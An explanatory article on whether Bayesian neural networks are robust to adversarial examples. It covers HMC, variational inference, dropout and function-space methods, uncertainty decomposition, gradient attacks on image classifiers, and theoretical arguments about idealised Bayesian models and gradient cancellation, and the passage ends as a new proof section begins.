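# Whether Bayesian neural networks are robust to adversarial examples

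## Bayesian neural networks and adversarial examples

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. To classify an input, it runs many networks drawn from that distribution and averages their predictions. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small allowed distance, so that a model misclassifies it. Ordinary networks are very vulnerable to such changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%.

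From 2017 on, several groups reported that BNNs resist adversarial attacks, or at least show high uncertainty when attacked. Feng, Rudner and colleagues dispute those reports in *Attacking Bayes* (2024). The disagreement depends on how a BNN forms its prediction, how closely practical methods approximate exact Bayesian inference, and what an attacker is allowed to do.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

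Let $w$ stand for all the weights of a network and $D$ for the training data, a set of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The modeller first picks a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive. Most work on BNNs uses independent Gaussians centred on zero. The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels in the training set:

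$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

Its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary training minimises. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

Ordinary training can also make use of a prior, but it keeps only the single $w$ at which the posterior density is highest. With a Gaussian prior this is the familiar practice of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A BNN keeps the whole distribution. Its prediction for a new input $x$ is the posterior predictive mean:

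$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m), \qquad w_m \sim p(w \mid D)$$

Each sampled network computes its own class probabilities, and the prediction is their average. Computing the integral exactly is intractable for a neural network, so in practice the prediction depends on the samples $w_m$.

### Four ways to obtain the samples

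Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape of height $U(w) = -\log[p(w)\,p(D \mid w)]$, where probable weights lie in the valleys. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) describes a version in which each iteration gives the particle a random Gaussian momentum and then simulates its motion for a set number of small steps. Let $H$ be the sum of the potential energy $U$ and the kinetic energy. The algorithm accepts the end point as the next sample with probability $\min[1, \exp(H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}})]$ and otherwise repeats the current weights as the next sample. Exact motion would conserve $H$, so the acceptance rule only corrects for the error of simulating in discrete steps. Both parts of the iteration leave the posterior unchanged, and the samples typically converge to it.

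In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied HMC to a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 simulation steps, and the full run of three chains took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training through the data. They checked convergence with a statistic that compares the spread of the pooled chains with the spread inside each chain, where a value near 1 is good. About 91% of the predicted probabilities scored below 1.1, although some individual weights scored very badly. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports a less favourable check on the same samples, in which the chains differ in accuracy by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image, noticeably more than samples within a chain do. HMC is the best available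 reference for the posterior of a network this size, but it is probably imperfect.

Variational inference (VI) turns sampling into optimisation. It takes a simple family of distributions $q(w \mid \theta)$ and adjusts $\theta$ to bring $q$ close to the posterior, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide. The unknown constant in Bayes' theorem does not depend on $\theta$, so the task reduces to minimising

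$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w \mid \theta) \,\|\, p(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)]$$

The KL term keeps $q$ close to the prior, and the other term rewards fit to the data. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, an algorithm for training with this objective. In its usual "mean-field" form, each weight has an independent Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each training step draws standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, sets $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, computes the loss at those weights, and backpropagates the gradient to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The method doubles the number of parameters, but after training, drawing another posterior sample only requires drawing new noise.

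The independent Gaussians used in mean-field VI cannot express correlations between weights, and they cover only one region of good solutions, although the true posterior may have many. Izmailov and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 test images, the most probable class under mean-field VI matched that of HMC 88.75% of the time, while one HMC chain matched the other two 94.01% of the time. On corrupted versions of the images, the figures fell to 75.47% and 86.00%. A deep ensemble, here 50 ordinary networks trained separately, matched HMC on 91.52% of the clean images, so it came closer to the posterior prediction than mean-field VI, which is designed to approximate the posterior.

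Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest of the four methods to apply, because any network already trained with dropout becomes an approximate BNN without further work. Dropout is a common training technique that sets randomly selected units of a network to zero on each pass. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and average the results. They prove that ordinary dropout training with weight decay in effect minimises the KL divergence between an approximating distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered model that places probabilities directly on functions. The approximating distribution is crude because each column of a weight matrix is either at its learned value or at zero.

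Weights matter only through the function they compute, so function-space VI, as developed by Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaces the KL term over weights with a KL term over functions. This term equals the largest divergence between the network outputs over all finite sets of inputs, which cannot be computed directly, so they approximate it in two steps. First, they linearise the network around its mean weights, which makes its outputs at any finite set of inputs Gaussian and gives the divergence a closed formula. Second, they take the maximum over only a few random sets of "context points", such as single-colour images or pictures from a related dataset. Both steps bias the estimate, and the paper describes the second as crude. At test time they draw weights from independent Gaussians, as in Bayes by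 Backprop, and run the network without linearising it.

The choice of context points affects all of the BNN's uncertainty estimates. Rudner and colleagues use a prior with high uncertainty at those points, so training pushes the BNN towards high uncertainty there and at similar inputs. This works well for distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones. However, it does not show how close the result is to the exact posterior, and the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues includes neither function-space VI nor Monte Carlo dropout.

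### Two sources of uncertainty

A BNN can give an uncertain prediction for different reasons, and the entropy of the prediction separates them. For class probabilities $p_k$ the entropy is $\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, in bits. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit when two classes have equal probability. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the posterior predictive mean, and it splits exactly into two parts:

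$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_{w}[p(y \mid x, w)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, w))\big]}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Expected data uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. It reflects noise in the data, such as a badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9. The rest of the predictive uncertainty is epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between the label and the weights. It measures how much one would learn about the label by finding out which weights are correct, and it is large when posterior samples make confident but conflicting predictions.

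Take two classes and two posterior samples.

| Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Average | Total | Expected data uncertainty | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

In the top two rows, the BNN makes the same prediction with the same total uncertainty. Only splitting that uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts shows that the samples agree in one case and conflict in the other, which is why some researchers expected epistemic uncertainty to be better at detecting unusual inputs. An attacker wants the result in the bottom row. If a change to the input makes every sample predict the same wrong class with high confidence, neither total nor epistemic uncertainty rises.

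### How an attack works

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. Given an input $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\eta$ that does the most damage within a radius $\varepsilon$:

$$\eta = \arg\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(\hat{y}(x + \eta),\, y\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction, $L$ is usually the cross-entropy loss, and the constraint means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The attack succeeds if the model misclassifies $x + \eta$. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual values of $\varepsilon$ are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. For a BNN, $\hat{y}$ is the posterior predictive mean, so the attacker must be careful about how to differentiate an average.

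Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose the model's score is $w^\top x$, with $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$. If an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at radius 0.3 the score moves by about 235 times the average weight size, although no single pixel contributes much. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

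The trick is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the loss at $x$, uses backpropagation to find its gradient with respect to each pixel, discards the size of the gradient and keeps its sign, and moves every pixel by the full radius:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\hat{y}(x), y)\big)$$

One gradient is a poor guide if the loss surface bends within the radius. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

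$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\hat{y}(x_t), y))\big)$$

Clipping moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the edge of the allowed range. Attackers commonly run 10, 20 or 40 steps. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls this core of small clipped steps iterative gradient sign and notes that it outperforms the single step.

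Neither method is sure to find the worst case, because the problem is not convex. PGD may fail against a model because no adversarial example exists within the radius, or because the model's gradients don't help the attacker find the ones that exist. The second case is called gradient masking. A low attack success rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Most studies of BNNs assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and all the parameters and can draw samples from the posterior. The attacker therefore knows every $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in mean-field VI, or the weights and the dropout rate in Monte Carlo dropout. The attacker does not need to know which networks the defender will draw at test time. Feng and colleagues, for instance, used 10 posterior samples in each step of the attack and 100 to compute the model's prediction. The usual measure is robust accuracy,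 the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

### Why a BNN might resist

One claim is that averaging over sampled networks protects accuracy. An attack follows the gradient of the loss, and if the sampled networks have gradients that point in opposing directions, these may cancel in the average and leave the attacker no gradient to follow. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, prove a version of this for infinitely wide BNNs, under assumptions about the shape of the data, and argue that it holds even when every sampled network is vulnerable on its own. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that averaging twelve ordinary networks helped little, but those networks were not samples from a posterior, and the proof depends on the posterior giving opposite gradients equal weight.

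Another claim is that uncertainty exposes an attack even when the prediction is wrong. Gal and Ghahramani point out that a standard network can assign a class probability close to 1 to an input far from anything in its training data. The training data does little to make posterior samples agree on such inputs. If adversarial examples lie away from the surface that contains real images, the samples should disagree on them, and a system could refuse to classify any input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Smith and Gal made this argument in 2018 for epistemic uncertainty in particular, using Monte Carlo dropout for inference.

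The last claim, a more modest one, is that Bayesian methods improve adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents adversarial training as a nested problem in which an inner search finds the worst change to each training input and an outer search adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed input. Feng and colleagues regard adversarial training as the only defence whose measured robustness at the standard radii has lasted. Several groups have combined it with a distribution over weights, hoping to do better than adversarial training of a single network. The relevant baseline is a single network given the same adversarial training, since the training alone would also make an ordinary network considerably more robust.

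## The argument that an ideal Bayesian model has no adversarial examples

A theorem supports the claim that uncertainty exposes adversarial inputs. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proves that a BNN cannot have adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. It must be invariant to every transformation of the input that leaves the class unchanged, and its epistemic uncertainty must be high away from the training data. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) cites the same paper under a bolder title, "Idealised Bayesian neural networks cannot have adversarial examples". The proof is short, and most of the dispute is about whether any real network comes close to meeting its conditions.

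### What counts as adversarial

The theorem covers two-class problems where the model's probability $p$ of class 1 varies continuously with the input. Gal and Smith pick a small threshold, for instance 0.1, written $\tau$ here because $\varepsilon$ already stands for the attacker's radius. A prediction is confident if $p > 1-\tau$ or $p < \tau$. An input is adversarial if it lies far from the training data and still gets a confident prediction, as when a network confidently classifies a patch of static as a digit. An input is also adversarial if it is a slightly changed copy of another input and the model confidently puts the two in different classes.

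Either way, an altered image counts as an adversarial example only if the model classifies it confidently. If a small change moves the prediction from 95/5 to 45/55, the model picks the wrong class and its robust accuracy falls, but the image is not an adversarial example under this definition. The theorem therefore rules out only confident errors. A model that was uncertain about every altered image would satisfy it.

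### The proof

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all transformations $T$ with $p(y \mid T(x)) = p(y \mid x)$ for every training input $x$. For photographs, it might contain small shifts and local deformations. Applying every $T$ to every training input gives an augmented training set, which may be infinite and is used only in the proof, not for training. An idealised network outputs exactly 1 on every augmented input with label 1 and exactly 0 on every one with label 0. Such a network can exist only if no augmented input has both labels. If all the networks in the posterior are idealised, their average output is also exactly 0 or 1 on these inputs.

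Now take an augmented training input $x$ with label 1. The BNN's output there is 1 and the output is continuous, so there is some distance $\delta_x$ within which $p$ stays above $1-\tau$. The same holds for label 0 with $p$ below $\tau$. Call the union of all these balls $\mathcal{D}'$. The uncertainty condition concerns everything outside it:

$$\mathcal{I}(y; w) > \mathcal{H}(\tau) \quad \text{for every } x \notin \mathcal{D}'$$

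With $\tau = 0.1$ the right-hand side is 0.47 bits. An input inside $\mathcal{D}'$ is in the ball of some training input, and the model confidently gives it that input's label. For an input outside, total uncertainty is at least as large as epistemic uncertainty, so

$$\mathcal{H}(p) \ge \mathcal{I}(y; w) > \mathcal{H}(\tau),$$

which is possible only if $\tau < p < 1-\tau$. The prediction is then not confident. Every input is either inside or outside, so none is adversarial.

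Taken literally, the uncertainty condition contradicts continuity. At the edge of $\mathcal{D}'$, the output can only just have reached $1-\tau$ or $\tau$, so total uncertainty there is at most $\mathcal{H}(\tau)$, but the condition requires the epistemic part alone to exceed $\mathcal{H}(\tau)$. This is easily fixed by requiring slightly less uncertainty outside the balls and using a slightly stricter threshold for confident predictions.

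A bigger limitation is that continuity guarantees a distance $\delta_x$ but doesn't determine its size, and the proof doesn't relate it to the attacker's radius, so the balls could be tiny. Gal and Smith acknowledge this. They point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier that answers "don't know" beyond a set distance also has no adversarial examples, but it rejects a great many valid inputs. They call this low coverage, and they include the invariance condition to secure coverage.

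They illustrate this with a task introduced by Gilmer and colleagues, in which the classes are two concentric spheres in many dimensions. A model with built-in rotation invariance needs only one training point from each sphere. An ordinary network with this invariance classifies both spheres correctly but may be confidently wrong anywhere else. A BNN without the invariance makes no confident errors but is uncertain on nearly all of both spheres. Only a BNN with the invariance classifies both spheres fully and is uncertain everywhere else.

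### A test on images of known density

To test whether a real BNN comes close to the ideal, Gal and Smith needed images whose probability they could compute. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST, which compresses each image to a point in a plane and can decode any point in the plane back into an image. They kept the points for the digits 0, 1 and 4, centred a small Gaussian on each, and decoded 5,000 samples from the resulting density to make their training set. Some of these images are ambiguous between digits, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

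They first attacked an ordinary convolutional network with gradient steps. As the images became adversarial, their density fell, even while they still looked like the originals. Next they sampled a BNN of the same design with HMC and measured its epistemic uncertainty on images decoded from a regular grid over the plane. Uncertainty correlated strongly with density, and was high where density was low. But this correlation was measured only on images the decoder can produce, and an attacker who changes pixels freely will create images that it can't.

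Gal and Smith gathered evidence about such inputs with the momentum iterative method, a many-step gradient attack that won a competition in 2017. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

| Model | Radius | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy under attack | Entropy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN (HMC) | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| BNN (HMC) | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
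| Ordinary network | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary network | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The attack was little more effective than noise against the BNN. At radius 0.2, it also left the BNN uncertain, whereas the ordinary network gave its wrong answers with almost full confidence. At radius 0.1, the two models were about equally uncertain under attack. The noise columns show, however, that noise changed the BNN's label several times as often as it changed the ordinary network's.

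The attack was also weaker than it could have been, so the 14% and 32% are best read as minimum figures. It drew one new posterior sample for each gradient step, so each step followed the gradient of a single network. Feng and colleagues note that an attack on a randomised classifier should instead target the loss of the expected prediction.

### Holes in dropout uncertainty

Gal and Smith then repeated the mapping on real MNIST digits with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout uncertainty broadly followed HMC uncertainty, but it had holes, which are regions far from any data where the dropout networks' predictions all matched and the HMC samples' predictions did not. An attacker can exploit these holes without gradients by laying a grid over the latent plane, measuring the model's uncertainty at each point, and decoding the low-uncertainty points farthest from the training data. In a small trial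 of 15 images, 76% of the garbage images made this way got a class probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a gradient attack.

Gal and Smith proposed defending with an ensemble of dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, because they expected the networks' holes to fall in different places. This partly worked. On MNIST, an ensemble of four cut the success rate of the momentum attack from 37% to 26% at radius 0.1, but only from 91% to 79% at radius 0.175. Gal and Smith also used epistemic uncertainty to tell attacked photographs of cats and dogs from clean ones. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.63 for one dropout network and 0.77 for an ensemble of five. The ensembles helped in both tests but fell far short of the ideal model in the theorem.

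### Two spheres and no noise

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, took the concentric spheres as a case in which all uncertainty is epistemic, since the labels contain no noise. With 500 dimensions and 1,000 training points, they ran Bayesian logistic regression on the squared coordinates, a model that can represent the correct boundary exactly. They drew the posterior samples by slice sampling, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, later described the models as BNNs trained with HMC, though they were simpler. The attacker could move any distance along a sphere to search for the point with the highest probability for the wrong class.

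| Method | Mean probability of true class, validation points | Highest wrong-class probability found | Same points, newly drawn ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC, prior with shared mean | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

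With MCMC, the attacker could still push the predicted probability just past one half, but not to a confident error. When Bekasov and Murray drew a second set of posterior samples, most of the points found against the first set no longer worked. The Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the curvature at the posterior's peak, was uncertain under attack but just as uncertain about ordinary validation points, so uncertainty under attack means little by itself. VI did nearly as well as MCMC although its fit to the posterior was visibly wrong, so closeness to the exact posterior did not decide the result here.

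A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a random resample of the training data. Textbooks often present it as a rough stand-in for the posterior, but it hardly helped against the attack. Adversarial points found for one ensemble also fooled a freshly trained one, and Bekasov and Murray conclude that the attack exploits the training method. Each member is still a single best fit, so the members probably share any bias in the fitting procedure, whereas the posterior also includes the other boundaries that fit the data. Carbone and colleagues' explanation is that bootstrap members differ along the data manifold but agree in the directions leading off it. That is hard to reconcile with this experiment, where the attacker never left the spheres on which the data lie.

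The last row is directly relevant to the invariance condition. On a sphere all the weights should be nearly equal. Bekasov and Murray knew the answer to the problem, so they built this into the prior by giving the weights a common unknown mean. Confidence on validation points rose to 1.000, and the attacker no longer found any misclassified points.

### Can anyone check the invariance condition?

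The relevant transformations are rotations for spheres, but nobody can list them for photographs, and Carbone and colleagues object that it is unclear how to check the condition in practice. The definition is also very demanding, because $\mathcal{T}$ contains *all* transformations that preserve the class, including one that turns each cat in the training set into a different cat. A network that is invariant to all of these transformations already labels every valid image correctly, so assuming the condition means assuming a good part of what one would like to prove.

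Gal and Smith concede that the transformations are hard to define for real data and suggest test accuracy as a substitute. They argue that a model with zero expected error must be invariant to every class-preserving transformation on almost all inputs. But the exceptions are enough for an attacker. In the sphere experiment, the single best fit had an error rate below $10^{-5}$ on 100,000 validation points, and Bekasov and Murray still found points on the spheres that it misclassified with over 99% confidence.

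### Uncertainty away from the data comes from the prior

Gal and Smith attribute the holes in dropout's uncertainty to approximate inference and call for better inference. Better inference would not necessarily fix them, because even exact inference does not guarantee uncertainty away from the data, as D'Angelo and Henning (2021) show in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Suppose a model class contains just two functions, which differ at every input. A few observations determine which one is right, and the posterior is then certain everywhere, including where there is no data.

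Neural networks are far more flexible, so D'Angelo and Henning turned to infinitely wide BNNs. These are Gaussian processes (GPs), distributions over functions, and for regression their posterior can be computed exactly. The variance at a new input $x$ is

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x, x) - \sum_i \beta_i(x)\, k(x, x_i)$$

where the kernel $k$ gives the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs, and the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the data and on $x$. For the RBF kernel, $k(x, x') = \exp(-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2l^2)$, the first term is constant and the sum is large only near training inputs. Uncertainty starts high everywhere and drops where there are data, which is what Gal and Smith's condition needs. The kernel of a ReLU network, the most common kind, lacks both properties: its prior variance changes from place to place, and its covariance does not behave like a measure of distance. On pairs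 of MNIST digits, an infinitely wide ReLU BNN with exact inference was less certain about one genuine test digit than about a picture of clothing. In two-dimensional problems, HMC on networks of moderate width gave much the same pattern as the infinite limit.

Gal and Smith say that their condition depends on the kernel, and they give sine activations, which lead to the RBF kernel, as an example that works. They also say that deep ReLU networks have been observed to become uncertain away from the data. However, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) show in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that ReLU BNNs with a Gaussian approximate posterior can stay confident far from the data. When an input is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the mean output and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so their ratio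 approaches a constant and confidence levels off below 1, possibly at a high value. Adding infinitely many ReLU features makes the variance grow as $\alpha^3$, and predictions far from the data then become uniform. Adversarial examples are usually very close to real data, so we can learn little about them from these limits.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes input directions in which even small changes can affect a Bayesian network's predictions. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so the first-layer weights attached to them are always multiplied by zero and have no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats weights as independent, the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. When a corner pixel is not black at test time, each network sampled from the posterior multiplies its value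 by random weights. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks those weights to zero, so the network ignores the pixel. Any linear dependency among the training inputs causes the same problem for the Bayesian network.

Under this prior, the random weights make the sampled networks disagree on inputs unlike the training data, as Gal and Smith want, but they also make the BNN less accurate on those inputs. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a BNN sampled with HMC scored 44% and a single ordinary network scored 69%, although the BNN was over 5 points better on clean images. The random weights may also explain why plain noise changed so many of the BNN's labels in Gal and Smith's experiment.

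A GP does not automatically supply the required uncertainty either. Grosse and colleagues attacked a GP classifier on two-class tasks, such as telling a 3 from an 8, by searching for the smallest change that produced a confident wrong answer without raising uncertainty above its level on the original input. The search always succeeded, with confidence at or just under the target of 0.95, though some of the changes to clothing images were large. BNNs also misclassified many of the altered inputs, often with high confidence and low uncertainty.

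### When the best possible classifier is vulnerable

With perfect inference, a perfect prior and unlimited data, a well-specified BNN would approach the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true distribution of each class to pick the most probable class for an input. No classifier is more accurate. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, work out when a tiny change to the input changes even this classifier's answer.

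Much depends on whether the classes have the same spread in their narrowest directions. If both are Gaussians with equal variance in every direction and means a distance $d$ apart, and $d$ is large compared with the spread, then almost every point is safe against any change smaller than $d/2$. The number of dimensions is irrelevant. Richardson and Weiss extend this to classes that lie close to curved surfaces, provided that the spread around the surfaces is equal. But suppose that along one direction class 1 has standard deviation $\sigma_1$, class 2 has a much larger $\sigma_2$, and the classes are otherwise alike. The optimal decision then flips at a distance of about

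$$\sigma_1 \sqrt{2 \ln(\sigma_2 / \sigma_1)}$$

from the centre. For $\sigma_1 = 0.01$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$ that is 0.03. Nearly all of class 1 lies within 0.03 of a boundary that is exactly where it should be.

To test this on images, Richardson and Weiss fitted mixtures of Gaussians to photographs of faces and to digits. They then sampled new datasets from the mixtures, which let them compute the optimal classifier. When the Gaussians had equal, narrow spreads, a face had to change by a mean Euclidean distance of 3.3 before the classifier switched its label from "male" to "female", and the change was plainly visible. After they added one broad Gaussian to each class, a mean distance of 0.9 was enough, and the change was almost imperceptible.

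Gal and Smith's uncertainty condition does not help in the unequal case, because the broad class has some density everywhere. No input is truly away from the data, so a confident answer of "class 2" just past the boundary is justified. Whether that answer counts as an error depends partly on the definition. Richardson and Weiss count any change of prediction as a successful attack. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) instead compares predictions with a true labelling. Under that definition, a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples when the data fill the whole input space, but can have them otherwise. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) finds no conflict between accuracy and robustness as long as some Bayes-optimal rule keeps a wide enough margin around the data, but notes that it is unknown whether the standard benchmarks allow such a margin at the usual radii.

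Much of the vulnerability seen in practice probably comes instead from ordinary training. Richardson and Weiss trained convolutional networks on all 15 of their datasets with equal spreads, where the optimal classifier is robust, and every network was accurate but vulnerable. When the task was to tell smiling faces from non-smiling ones, an attacker needed a mean change of 3.14 to fool the optimal classifier and 0.86 to fool the network. Training on up to a million images made no significant difference. Fooling a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, trained on the same data, took a mean change of 2.23, so a robust solution could be learned from that data. Richardson and Weiss did not test a BNN.

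## The proof that input gradients cancel in very wide Bayesian networks

An average of networks can be flat in a direction where every network in it is steep. Take inputs with two coordinates, and suppose that all real data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, where the correct output is $x_1$. Consider two networks that compute

$$f_+(x) = x_1 + 5x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_-(x) = x_1 - 5x_2$$

Both networks fit every data point perfectly, and both are easy to attack. At the point $(1, 0)$ the correct output is 1, but raising $x_2$ by 0.3 moves $f_+$ to 2.5 and $f_-$ to −0.5. The average of the two networks is $x_1$, so an attacker who differentiates it finds no slope across the line.

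Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that the posterior of a very wide BNN produces this cancellation at almost every data point. The same six researchers, with Bortolussi as first author, published a proof for a narrower case in 2022. Feng and colleagues successfully attacked the networks tested in these papers but still call the theory of vanishing gradients correct.

Both papers split the gradient at a point on the data manifold into a parallel part, which points along the manifold, and an orthogonal part, which points off it. In the example, the parallel part is the slope in $x_1$ and the orthogonal part is the slope of 5 or −5 in $x_2$.

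### The argument of 2020

Carbone and colleagues work in the limit of infinite width and infinite data. They rely on earlier proofs that gradient descent then drives the loss to zero everywhere on the data manifold. They define a fully trained BNN as a collection of networks that have all reached zero loss there, so the networks agree on the manifold but may differ off it. They prove that the loss gradient, averaged over the posterior, is zero at almost every point of a smooth manifold.

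If the loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, it does not change as the input moves along the manifold, so the parallel gradient is zero. If the data filled the whole input space around some point, every direction from that point would lie along the manifold, so the whole gradient would be zero and a gradient attack would have no direction to follow. A perfectly fitted network can therefore be vulnerable to gradient attacks only where the data have fewer dimensions than the input space, though low-dimensional data do not make it vulnerable at every point.

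The proof next pairs each fitted network $f$, whose orthogonal gradient at the attacked point $\hat{x}$ is $v$, with a network that gives the same outputs on all the data but has orthogonal gradient $-v$ at $\hat{x}$. This partner is $f + g$, where $g$ is zero on the manifold and outside a small ball around $\hat{x}$, and has slope $-2v$ at $\hat{x}$. For $f_+$ in the example, one could use $g(x) = -10\,x_2\,b(x)$, where $b$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at $\hat{x}$ and fades to 0 nearby. An infinitely wide network can represent $f + g$, so some setting of the weights computes it. The partner network may differ between attacked points.

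Bortolussi and colleagues later strengthened this step. A smooth function on a manifold can be extended to the whole input space with almost any slope off the manifold, and wide networks with smooth, bounded activations can approximate both a function and its first derivatives. So a network can learn the correct function perfectly on the data and still have an arbitrarily large orthogonal gradient.

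In the last step, Carbone and colleagues argue that with an uninformative prior, all networks that agree on the manifold get the same posterior weight because they have the same likelihood. They count both a uniform distribution and a wide Gaussian as uninformative. Each gradient $v$ is then paired with an equally weighted $-v$, so the average is zero.

The 2020 theorem concerns the gradient of the loss, which by the chain rule is the gradient of the output multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For squared error and cross-entropy, that derivative is zero when the fit is perfect. If the theorem is taken literally, the loss gradient would then vanish for each network separately, leaving nothing to cancel. The substantial claim is about the gradient of the output, which the 2022 theorems use instead.

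### Why pairs are not enough

Even if every network has a partner with the same likelihood and the opposite slope in $x_2$, the average slope can still be nonzero. Suppose that 90% of the posterior probability falls on weights that compute $x_1 + 5x_2$ and 10% on their partners, which compute $x_1 - 5x_2$. The average slope in $x_2$ is then $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 5 = 4$.

A uniform prior does not rule this out. It gives equal probability density to two settings of the weights that fit equally well, but any single setting has probability zero, so the average depends on the volume of weight space that produces each slope. Many settings compute the same function, and one function may take up far more volume than another.

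A Gaussian prior adds a further difficulty, because it makes large weights less probable. If the prior has standard deviation $s$, the posterior densities of a network $w$ and its partner $w'$ have the ratio

$$\frac{p(w' \mid D)}{p(w \mid D)} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|w'\|^2 - \|w\|^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

A partner built by adding a local bump may well need larger weights than the original. Widening the prior brings the ratio for any given pair closer to 1, but it doesn't correct for unequal volumes.

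Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They note that averaging over an arbitrary distribution of weights is not enough. For the gradients to cancel, the set of weights with a given gradient must have the same probability as the set with the opposite gradient. Although the introduction of the 2020 paper refers to a proof, they call the paper's conclusion a conjecture and then set out to prove it.

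### From wide networks to Gaussian processes

The new proof calculates the average directly instead of pairing networks. This is possible because an infinitely wide BNN is a GP, whose posterior mean has a formula.

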